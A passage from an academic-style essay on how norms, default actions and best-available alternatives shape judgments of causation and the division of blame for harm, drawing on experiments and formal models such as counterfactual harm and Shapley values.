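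Hitchcock and Knobe offer a psychological explanation. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something more normal in its place, and seldom the reverse. If the outcome changes in the imagined situation, they call the abnormal event a cause. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a traffic accident on his way home, and then completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to write that he had left at the regular time if the story said he had left work early, and that he had taken his regular route if it said he had taken an unusual one.

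Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the effect of rules. In their story, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

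Participants rated one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did. Hitchcock and Knobe report average ratings of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7. Halpern and Hitchcock give a figure for the professor equivalent to one point higher on that scale. A replication by Justin Sytsma and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When Sytsma's team changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant's behavior was the same.

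The story also allows a direct comparison between the usual-behavior and compliance references. In a version by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby, professors always took pens against the rules, and assistants never took them although they were allowed to. If usual behavior were the reference, the assistant would bear all the blame for breaking a habit, and the professor would bear none. Participants tended to say instead that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

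Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people have such a selective notion of cause because it directs attention to what we should change. Stopping either the professor or the assistant would have saved a pen, but stopping the professor enforces a reasonable rule, while stopping the assistant inconveniences someone who followed it. Preferring to change what is abnormal also makes sense in a factory. If Jane started oiling machines whenever Lauren forgot, Jane might neglect her own work, and the two would have to keep checking with each other.

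### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock turned these ideas into a formal theory. They start with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that give the outcome of any combination of values. They then rank possible worlds by how normal each one is, where a world is a list of values for the variables in the model.

Suppose a homeowner goes away in hot weather, her neighbor doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. The equation is

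D = H × (1 − W).

| World | H | W | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cool weather, no watering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot weather, watering | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To count as a cause, a factor needs a "witness", a world in which changing that factor, sometimes along with other things, prevents the outcome. The witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened. The world with cool weather is the witness for the weather, and the world in which the neighbor waters is the witness for the neighbor's failure to water. If a factor has several witnesses, how good a cause it is depends on the most normal one.

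If the neighbor had no reason to water the flowers, the watering world is less normal than what happened, and only the weather is a cause. If the neighbor had promised to water them, the watering world is at least as normal as what happened, and the failure to water is also a cause. Which of the two is the better cause then depends on how normal the watering world is compared with the cool world.

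Halpern and Hitchcock use the same device to describe disagreements among philosophers who can all accept the same equation. A philosopher who thinks omissions are never causes always ranks doing nothing as more normal than acting. One who thinks omissions are full causes can rank the two witnesses equally, but must then count every neighbor on the street as a cause.

### From a ranking to a reference profile

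Defaults in these models play the same role as the reference behavior in a harm game. But a harm game needs a fixed reference profile, and a ranking of worlds may not determine one.

The two cars at the icy junction show why. Suppose custom requires one car to give way but doesn't settle which. The world in which only car 1 brakes then ties for most normal with the world in which only car 2 does. As the right-of-way cases showed, whichever car brakes in the reference profile bears all the blame, but the ranking gives no reason to choose one world over the other.

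Halpern and Hitchcock allow a ranking to leave two worlds unordered, instead of tied, when one person behaves more normally in the first world and another behaves more normally in the second. They also compare each candidate cause with its own witness. In the pen story, the assistant still takes a pen in the professor's witness, and the professor still takes one in the assistant's. This resembles changing one contributor at a time, except that the result is an order from better to worse causes, with no amounts to add up or turn into percentages.

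Kaiserman, in a seminar abstract, suggests a rule that comes closer to giving a reference profile. We list an event and its alternatives, and treat the highest-ranked one as the default. If each contributor has one option that ranks above all their other options, whatever the other contributors do, these options together form a reference profile. The rule gives no reference profile at the junction, because whether car 1 should brake depends on whether car 2 does.

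Going from a profile to a ranking is easier. Once we know each contributor's typical behavior, we can rank one world above another if at least one contributor behaves more typically in the first world and none behaves less typically. Halpern and Hitchcock use this rule as a rough guide and develop a fuller method in a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013).

### When breaking a rule lowers the rating

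In the pen story, the problem arises only if both people take a pen. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, also tested outcomes that either of two acts could bring about alone. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector goes off only if at least two people are in the room, and others read that one person is enough. Suzy follows the rules in every version, but in some versions Billy enters when he is not supposed to.

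Icard and colleagues used four such stories in their first experiment. Each participant read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The analysis included the 426 of 480 participants who answered both comprehension questions correctly. The second experiment used the same design with unlikely events instead of broken rules, and its analysis included 370 of 480 participants.

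| Average rating | Both acts needed | Either act enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Billy breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| The event is likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| The event is unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |

Breaking the rule raised Billy's rating when the outcome needed both acts and lowered it when either act was enough. The same pattern held for unlikely events. The drop was smaller than the rise, but it was statistically significant in both experiments. Its size did not differ significantly between stories.

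In earlier experiments, Kominsky and colleagues asked participants about Suzy instead. When the detector needed both people, participants rated her as less of a cause if Billy was breaking a rule. When one person was enough, Billy's violation made no difference to how they rated her.

Icard and colleagues did not compare these results with a harm game, so the comparison here is new. Let r₁ and r₂ be the chances that Billy and Suzy would enter the room under the reference. Their actual chances are 1. By the formulas for the two cars and the two campfires, Billy's share of the outcome is

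- ½ (1 − r₁)(1 + r₂) if it needs both people, and
- ½ (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) if either is enough.

A rule against Billy's entering lowers r₁. In the first case this raises his share, just as it raised his rating. In the second case the rule lowered his rating, but it never lowers his share, which rises unless r₂ is 1. If the norm requires Suzy to be there, r₂ is 1. The detector would then have gone off even if everyone had complied, so both shares are zero whether or not Billy breaks a rule.

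Icard and colleagues explain the ratings with a formula of their own. They suggest that people judge an act by imagining it sometimes happening and sometimes not, and that they imagine it happening more often the more normal it is. When people imagine the act not happening, they keep the other person's act in place and check whether the outcome disappears. When they imagine it happening, they let the other person's act vary and check whether the outcome still occurs. With r₁ and r₂ now standing for how often people imagine each act, the strength of Billy's act as a cause is

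- (1 − r₁) × 1 + r₁ × r₂ if the outcome needs both acts, and
- (1 − r₁) × 0 + r₁ × 1 = r₁ if either is enough.

The second line has a zero because Suzy's presence sets off the detector even without Billy. The less normal Billy's entry is, the more often people imagine him staying away, and the more often they find that his absence would have made no difference.

The table below applies both methods with the same numbers, 0.5 for an act the rules permit and 0 for one they forbid. Suzy's act is always permitted.

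| Outcome needs | Billy's entry | Billy's share | Suzy's share | Billy's strength | Suzy's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both acts | Permitted | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both acts | Forbidden | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Either act | Permitted | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either act | Forbidden | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the outcome needs both acts, Billy's violation raises his share and lowers Suzy's, which matches people's judgments. When either act is enough, his violation doubles both shares, but people rated Billy lower and Suzy the same.

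The match is only partial even when the outcome needs both acts. In a later study of 1,008 people, Knobe, Icard and other colleagues found that a violation raises the violator's rating more if the other person is also breaking a rule, as the strength formula predicts. In the harm game, by contrast, the violation adds 0.375 to Billy's share if Suzy's act is permitted but 0.25 if it is forbidden.

The strength formula also has a weakness. If the two acts are equally normal, it never makes a permitted act a stronger cause when either act is enough for the outcome than when both are needed. In the first experiment, however, the average rating for a permitted act was 4.18 when either was enough and 3.37 when both were needed.

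None of this is a good reason to change how a harm game divides blame. Participants rated how much Billy caused a detector to go off, which is a different task from dividing the cost of a harm. If a court copied the pattern in their ratings, Vincenzo could reduce his share of the cost of the burned lodge by proving that his campfire was illegal.

### Are people really judging accountability?

Participants in these experiments may have been judging blame rather than causation. The word "caused" can suggest fault, so someone who hears that Professor Smith caused the problem may think the question is whether he is to blame for it. Other psychologists have proposed that disapproval of a person biases judgments about what that person caused. Both explanations fit the original pen experiment.

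Hitchcock and Knobe tried to separate the effect of violating a norm from the effect of being to blame. They ran a questionnaire with 3,422 participants, including 327 professional philosophers or people with doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a hospital patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign the request. Hospital policy forbids the drug for this condition because of its possible side effects. The doctor signs anyway, and the patient recovers with no side effects. Nobody is to blame for a recovery, but participants rated the doctor's decision higher as its cause (3.9 out of 7) than the pharmacist's (2.5).

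This doesn't fully rule out accountability, because people can be answerable for good results as well as bad ones. A doctor who overrides a policy takes responsibility for whatever follows. The average rating was also slightly below the midpoint of the scale, so participants hardly endorsed the claim that the doctor caused the recovery.

Another of their stories is about a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants gave the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers gave them 5.3 and 3.5, so training in philosophy did not remove the effect. The story involves no people, so it is hard to see how these ratings could reflect judgments of accountability.

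Accountability is an even weaker explanation of Icard and colleagues' results for cases where each act alone was enough to produce the outcome. If disapproval made people call Billy a cause, his rating should have risen when he broke a rule, but it fell. Icard and colleagues accept that motives may play some part. In their first experiment, breaking a rule raised the rating least in the one story with a good outcome, possibly because participants were reluctant to credit a good result to someone who had behaved badly.

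### Does causation itself need defaults?

People's judgments can depend on norms even if causation doesn't. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no philosophical right to call just one of them the cause. On this view, the spark and the oxygen are equally causes of a fire, and norms only affect which of them we mention. Quillien and Lucas (2023) study this kind of choice in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, starting from the observation that every event has many causes.

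Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue against building defaults into causal models. They object that defaults complicate the models without clear limits on what counts as a default, don't solve the problems they were introduced to solve, and fit poorly with the most plausible psychological account of how norms affect thinking in general.

One of those problems is that two cases can have the same equations but seem to have different causes. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. Both seem to be causes. Now suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Yet few people would say the antidote caused him to survive.

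Halpern and Hitchcock solve this with defaults. Normally nobody puts either poison or antidote into coffee. The antidote's witness, the alternative world used to test whether it is a cause, contains poison and no antidote. That world is less normal than the actual one because of the poison and more normal because the antidote is absent. The two worlds therefore can't be ranked by normality, and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock also give a second solution, which they call arguably preferable. If the model includes a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, the equations give the right answer without defaults, because no neutralizing took place. This supports Blanchard and Schaffer, at least for this example.

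A harm game can distinguish the two cases without the extra variable. If the reference is no lightning and no match, the game divides the fire equally between the lightning and the arsonist. If the reference is no poison and no antidote, the man also survives in the reference case, so the game attributes none of his survival to the bodyguard.

Halpern and Hitchcock also defend defaults by citing cases where people agree on the equations but disagree about the cause, as philosophers do about the neighbor and the flowers. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, thinks this argument is vulnerable if it is meant to describe how people reason, because a critic can try to adjust the causal model instead of adding defaults. Philosophers have not settled the question, and Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, still makes causation depend on which states of the world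 we regard as defaults.

A common worry is that defaults make causation depend on people's values. In one experiment, opponents and supporters of abortion rights disagreed about what had caused the death of a fetus. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective, and that picking out the causes of a particular event was never purely factual. They expect people to give reasons for their choice of defaults, as a lawyer would have to in court.

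The experiments can't settle this dispute, because norms could affect the ratings in the same way whether they are part of causation or only influence which causes people select. Analyzing a harm game doesn't require settling it, since both sides can accept the same account of how much harm each combination of conduct produces and then treat the reference profile as an openly normative choice. Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint about unclear limits is more serious for harm games, because different norms often give different defaults for the same person.

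Jonathan Livengood raised a case of this kind with Halpern and Hitchcock, in which the homeowner asked the neighbor to water the flowers even though everyone knew the neighbor was unreliable. Livengood asked whether people could avoid responsibility by becoming known for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch is that the neighbor would be just as culpable, but people would also see the homeowner as part of the cause because they chose someone unreliable.

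In a harm game, the division of blame depends on the reference behaviors chosen for the neighbor and the homeowner. Suppose the neighbor's reference is doing what the homeowner asked. If the homeowner's reference is the choice she actually made, the neighbor bears all the blame. If her reference is choosing someone reliable, the flowers' death requires both her choice and the neighbor's neglect, so each bears half. The equal division assumes a norm that people should choose their helpers carefully, which someone would have to argue for.

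## A default policy as the reference

People can agree on a norm more easily before a harm than after it, when everyone can see which contributors each norm would clear of blame. A default policy, such as a clinical guideline or a machine's factory settings, fixes the reference behavior in advance, even if contributors have no duty to follow it.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) worked out this comparison in detail in *Counterfactual harm*. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, in which an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. "Without it" is as unclear here as in a harm game, so they compare the act with a default action instead. Whoever asks about the harm has to specify that default.

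Let a be the actual action, y its outcome and ā the default action. Let U be the utility of the person affected, a number for how well off they are, and let y* be an outcome that the default might have brought. The harm is

h = Σ P(y*) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

The sum runs over every possible y*, and P(y*) is its probability given everything we know about the case, including what actually happened. The comparison therefore keeps the same patient in the same circumstances and changes only the action. Because of the "max", outcomes in which the person would have done no better under the default add nothing to the sum. Reversing the subtraction gives the formula for benefit.

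Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but doctors prefer treatment 1. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of surviving without treatment, so the harm h to that patient is 0.5. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so its expected harm is 0.1 per patient.

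Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The difference, 0.3, is the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A harm game that used the risk of death would include only the 0.3, as a credit, and would leave out the 10% of patients who would have lived without the treatment but died with it.

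Richens and colleagues suggest that machines take this harm into account by choosing actions that maximize U − λh, where λ sets how much extra benefit must justify each unit of harm. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, a lower dose cut the harm by 90% and reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

In the simplest case from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, though he would have been better off with them. It seems wrong to say that she harmed him. She had no obligation to give him anything, so they take not giving as the default. If Bob's utility is 1 with clubs and 0 without, the harm is h = max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is handing over the clubs, and h = max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

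By this formula, as with the two cars, anyone who follows the default does no harm, whatever happens next.

### The patient with a rare reaction

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) think this property is a serious flaw. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard, very reliable medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to follow the clinical guideline. The doctor did so, so h is zero, even though the medicine clearly harmed the patient.

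Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true and doesn't make the default action a good one. Someone who asks whether the medicine hurt the patient is probably comparing it with no treatment, and under that default the medicine does count as harmful. Following the guideline is the right default for a different question, such as whether a doctor harmed a patient by ignoring it and withholding treatment.

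Beckers and colleagues object that this provides no systematic rule for choosing the default, and that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one.

Their objection works against a general definition of harm, because whether a medicine injured someone shouldn't depend on what a guideline recommends. It is weaker against a method for dividing blame, because a share of zero seems right for a doctor who followed a sound guideline, even if the patient was injured.

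### A default level of utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of utility, d. An act harms someone if the outcome leaves them below d and the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The second condition is contrastive causation, which compares an act and its outcome with an alternative act and its outcome.

If d is the patient's health before taking the medicine, the allergic patient ends up below d, which withholding the medicine would have prevented. The doctor's prescription therefore caused harm even though it followed the guideline. If d is Bob's ordinary situation, being without golf clubs does not put him below d. If he were the caddy of a professional golfer who had bought him clubs every season, d could plausibly include the clubs, and withholding them would then be a harm.

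The causal condition matters when nobody could have reached d. Suppose surgery can relieve a disease only temporarily. A patient who has the surgery remains below normal health, but no alternative would have been better, so the surgery did no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max{0, min(d, u′) − u},

where u is the actual utility and u′ is the utility of the better outcome in the causal comparison. If there are several such outcomes, they use the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is $20, but Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4 and not $19, because $5 was the most she could have left.

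This measure changes the verdict on the two treatments. If d is set to being cured, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

Beckers and colleagues reject no treatment as the default partly because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, so doing nothing would be better than treatment 2. That follows if the doctor's only goal is to minimize harm. But under the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment is worth 0.5, so doing nothing is better only if λ exceeds 3 (a new calculation).

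### Uncertainty and more than one person

When the outcome is uncertain, Beckers and colleagues start with the expected harm, which weights each possible harm by its probability. The choice of d can then reverse a decision. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery restores full health (utility 1) with probability 0.9 and kills the patient (utility 0) with probability 0.1.

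| Default utility | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Full health, 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Stable on medication, 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

By the formula above, surgery does less harm than medication if the patient's default is full health, and medication does less if the patient has become used to living with the illness. In the first case, Beckers and colleagues instead measure both treatments directly against full health, which gives a harm of 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery, but the order is the same.

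They also allow the weights to differ from the true probabilities, because people often ignore very small risks or exaggerate them. In their example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Most buyers want the faster car. Giving such small risks a weight of zero explains this preference, but it would be a poor basis for blame, because the faster setting would cause about 500 more fatal crashes over a billion trips.

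The simplest way to measure harm to several people is to add up the individual harms. Beckers and colleagues add a penalty if an identifiable group suffers much more on average than everyone else. They think simple addition, with suitable defaults, is enough to rule out forced organ donation. In the organ donation case, Billy is healthy and five hospital patients will die without his organs. They argue that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

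The second half of this argument fails if "current state of health" means what it seems to. The patients are alive now and will die without the organs, so they end up below their default, and an available alternative would have saved them. Leaving Billy alone harms nobody only if each patient's default is the death that will follow if the hospital does nothing, which makes the default outcome depend on a default action.

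### From default actions to default outcomes

Someone must therefore still choose the default, even when it is an outcome instead of an action. Beckers and colleagues accept this and give no general recipe for setting d. They think it an advantage that their definition can show exactly where two people disagree. For example, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in many European countries, who cannot.

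Some cases have no natural choice of d. Richens and colleagues imagine that Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. If d is the $1 he started with, he ends up no lower than d, so the theft counts as no harm. To count the whole theft as harm, d must be at least 1 + K, so how much Bob should have had depends on how much Alice chose to steal. Beckers and colleagues answer that their notion of harm is morally neutral and doesn't measure wrongdoing. A default action is more useful here for dividing blame, because if the reference is no theft and no gift, Alice's share is K and Eve's is −K.

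A default utility d also can't replace a reference profile. It can help define the harm H, for instance as the amount by which someone's utility falls below d. But to calculate v(S), we still have to specify what everyone outside S does. Even if we set d to Mrs. Webb's health before her fall, we don't know how the hospital behaves when only the bank has switched to its actual conduct.

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, uses a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if it makes them worse off than they were before. This baseline leaves less room for choice, because someone's earlier situation is a question of fact. It gives plausible answers for the allergic patient, who became worse off, and for Bob, who never had the golf clubs.

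A historical baseline still requires a choice about how far back to look. In the shop, Bob has no clubs just before or just after the clerk refuses to hand them over, so his loss appears only if we go back to before he paid. A historical baseline also seems to count too little neglect as harm. If a doctor withholds a cure from someone with a stable illness, the patient is no worse off than before, even if every guideline required treatment.

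### Keeping the deadlier gun

Another common default is whatever people are already doing. *The Application Matters*, a May 2026 post on a statistics blog, tests this default with Russian roulette. A player has a six-chamber gun and may switch to a seven-chamber gun, each with one chamber loaded. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, the probability that switching saves a player who would have died with the old gun is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The probability that it kills a player who would have survived with the old gun is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the value of switching is 6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42, so the player should keep the deadlier gun. This is the penalty from *Counterfactual harm* with λ = 1 and the old gun as the default.

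If the default is instead the seven-chamber gun, switching to six chambers saves with probability 5/42 and kills with probability 6/42, so the player should again keep the default (a new calculation). The right choice therefore depends on which gun the player already has.

The result also depends on the two guns' outcomes being independent. If the seven-chamber gun killed only players whom the six-chamber gun would also have killed, switching to it would save 1/42 of players and kill nobody, and the same rule would favor switching. In medicine, nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under both treatments, so a trial can't normally determine which case applies.

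According to the post, Koch and co-authors replied that a physician could reasonably stay with standard care for this reason, because a utility function represents the decision-maker's preferences. Individual doctors may well have such a preference, but it is much harder to defend as a policy, since keeping the old gun would lead to 1,000 extra deaths among 42,000 players.

A default that follows current practice also changes whenever practice does. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, illustrate a possible consequence with a hypothetical case of latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

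| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, so strong antibiotics become standard care. At least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, so weak antibiotics become the new standard. Each change looks acceptable when compared with the default at the time, but at least two thirds of patients end up worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

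This cycle arises because the comparison counts how many people do worse and ignores by how much. When Sawant and Stensrud score the six outcomes from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. With those scores, expected harm equals expected benefit in every comparison, so the formula Richens and colleagues use would give no reason to switch.

### Who writes the defaults

Whoever sets the default can affect the verdict in advance. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that suddenly detects a stationary car ahead. Its software allows it either to do nothing, which would severely injure its driver, Bob, or to hit the safety fence, which would injure him less. It hits the fence. If the default is doing nothing, the car has benefited Bob. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. But the manufacturer chose the car's options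 and did not include alerting the driver.

A hospital could do something similar. Suppose its diagnostic system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses a tumor that a doctor would probably have found. If the default is the hospital's policy of using the system, the missed tumor does not count as a harm.

An analyst has the same power where no official default exists. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining what groups of software agents do together, compares each agent with a baseline policy that the analyst selects, such as acting at random, doing nothing or following an earlier, weaker policy. An agent that causes damage may look helpful when compared with an earlier policy that caused more.

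Changing one contributor's default can move blame to another contributor. Suppose a family doctor and a specialist each prescribe a drug to the same patient. Either drug alone causes serious bleeding with probability 0.02, and both together with probability 0.30. The table gives the doctors' shares of the risk under four pairs of defaults (new calculations).

| Family doctor's default | Specialist's default | Family doctor | Specialist | Total |
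|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | Prescribe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prescribe | Don't prescribe | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Don't prescribe | Prescribe | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Don't prescribe | Don't prescribe | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A professional body that writes the specialists' guideline could therefore protect its members by making "prescribe" their default and leaving the family doctors to check for dangerous combinations.

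In the first row, each guideline is sensible by itself, since a 2% risk may be worth taking to treat a serious illness. Together they produce a 30% risk, and neither doctor bears any blame for it. Testing each default separately would not reveal the problem.

We can add the body that wrote the guidelines as a contributor, as we did with the regulator that issued lax permits for the lake. Suppose one body wrote both guidelines and should have told specialists not to add the second drug. Each doctor's default is to follow whatever the guidelines say, and both doctors did. The reference risk is then 0.02, and that body bears the remaining 0.28.

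## The best available alternative as the reference

If we compare what the contributors did with the best they could have done, nobody has to write a default in advance. Formal papers on blame often make this comparison, usually without arguing for it. Mu and Najib do cite a principle, that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it by acting differently. That is a good reason to ask whether a better option existed, but it doesn't justify using the best option as the standard instead of, for example, a reasonable one.

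### What a group could have prevented

Friedenberg and Halpern begin with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all do, and the fish die out. Individually, the fishermen are hardly to blame, because none of them could have saved the fish alone. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first measure how blameworthy groups are.

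A group may have had several ways to coordinate, such as paying for sensors that detect overfishing. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome given what the group did, p′ the probability under one alternative, and c the extra cost of that alternative (zero if it is no dearer). The group's blameworthiness relative to the alternative is

max(0, p − p′) × (M − c) / M,

where M sets how much cost excuses. An alternative that costs almost M more than what the group did adds almost no blame. The group's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any of its alternatives gives, and the Shapley value divides the result for the full group among its members. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on limits, the full group's blameworthiness is close to 1 and each of them bears about a hundredth. If no two of them speak the same language, coordination is very costly and nobody bears much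 blame.

In their worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. All seven think it would be better if the bill passed, but five vote no for outside reasons, and it fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also believed that any n members could, at a cost of 100n, pressure the committee and raise each of those probabilities by 5n percentage points, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000.

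Given her beliefs, pressure from all seven members would have reduced the probability of failure by 0.453. Discounting this for the pressure's cost of 700 gives the committee a blameworthiness of 0.390 (which implies that M is 5,000), of which her share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost 500, her share would have been 0.120, but the committee's total would have stayed the same. The full committee's best plan doesn't need her vote, but the best plan for some smaller groups does.

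All these probabilities come from one person's beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern also allow using the beliefs she should have had, so a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe is still blameworthy.

### Two constructions that mirror each other

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, studies teams of agents that act repeatedly toward a shared goal. The agents' policies together produce a return, which is the total reward the team can expect, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The blame to divide is the gap between the return of the best joint policy and the return of the actual one. For each group S, Δ(S) is how much the return would have risen if S had switched to its best policy while everyone else kept theirs. The paper then calculates the Shapley value from these gaps.

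Mu and Najib's game runs in the opposite direction: the members of S repeat what they did, and everyone outside S minimizes the harm.

The two constructions give the same shares when the harm is the negative of the return. In both, some contributors stick to their actual conduct and the rest do the best they can in response, so

v(S) = actual harm − Δ(everyone outside S).

Rearranging gives Δ(S) = v(N) − v(N without S). The game of gaps is therefore the dual of Mu and Najib's game, and the two cars' shares are the same in both. This derivation is new. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure would be the same gap, with the probability of the outcome as the harm, if coordination cost nothing, beliefs were accurate and groups could change only their own members' conduct.

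### A reference that depends on the group

The earlier argument for reversing the direction relied on a fixed reference profile, which these constructions lack. It still works because the improvers' conduct depends only on who sticks to their actual conduct, so both directions pass through the same combinations. But a contributor's best option can change from one group to the next.

Suppose two cyclists, Ana and Ben, approach each other on a narrow path. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Ana keeps left, Ben keeps right, and they crash. Ben's best option, given that Ana keeps left, is to keep left too, and Ana's best option, given that Ben keeps right, is to keep right. Either could have avoided the crash, so v({Ana}) and v({Ben}) are both 0, and each bears half the blame.

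No fixed profile produces these numbers. Such a profile would have Ben keep left and Ana keep right, but then they would also crash in the reference case, and v(∅) would be 1 instead of 0. If the rule on the path is to keep right, Ana gets all the blame under the compliance reference, while the best-alternative reference does not depend on the rule.

Re-optimizing makes no difference when each contributor has an option that is best whatever the others do, as braking is for the two cars. Where it does matter, it rules out negative shares, because each contributor who switches to their actual conduct leaves one fewer person to limit the harm and so can't reduce it.

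Using the best available alternative as the reference changes the result for the nurse who carelessly forgot to give a lethal prescription. Her share was −4 when the reference was due care. In a new calculation, she and the doctor each bear half of the harm of 1. But this assumes that she would have given a correct prescription and withheld a lethal one, which requires her to know the difference.

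### Ability and unavoidable harm

Under this reference, a contributor's blame rises with its ability. Mu and Najib think that if car 2 could always stop on the ice, it should bear more of the blame than car 1. Their formula gives this result. In a new calculation, car 2's share rises from 0.24 to 0.60, and car 1's falls from 0.64 to 0.40.

This seems right if the difference in ability is nobody's fault. But if car 2 stops badly because its owner let the tires wear out, the owner's neglect reduces car 2's share of the blame. We can correct this by including new tires among the alternatives, but then we have to decide how far back in time the alternatives should go.

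This reference also excludes harm that nobody could have prevented, without relying on a norm that may be faulty. When the permits for the three plants by the lake were too lax to save the fish, the compliance reference left no blame to divide. The best alternative for each plant is to discharge nothing, so each bears a third of the blame.

If discharging nothing is always best in that example, the plants have to answer for every unit, including those that a sensible regulator would allow. Using the best alternative as the reference is then the same as using absence. To avoid this, we have to count what the plants would lose by stopping. Friedenberg and Halpern do so with their discount, and a return can do so if it includes the value of what the plants produce.

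### Do we really need no norm?

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, applied a version of this reference to three simulated crashes based on records from the US road-safety agency. At each moment before a crash, some vehicles switch to the action that makes a crash least likely while the others do what they actually did. After that moment, every vehicle drives as safely as possible. Niu and colleagues add up the results over all moments, calculate Shapley values and scale them to sum to 1.

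| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 |
| A car leaving a gas station merges into a truck's path | Car 1, truck 0 |

The motorcycle bears half the blame because it could have stopped, even though many people would say the car making the U-turn should have waited. The truck bears none because its only option in the model was to continue in its lane. If the truck had been able to stop in time in the model, it would presumably have shared the blame.

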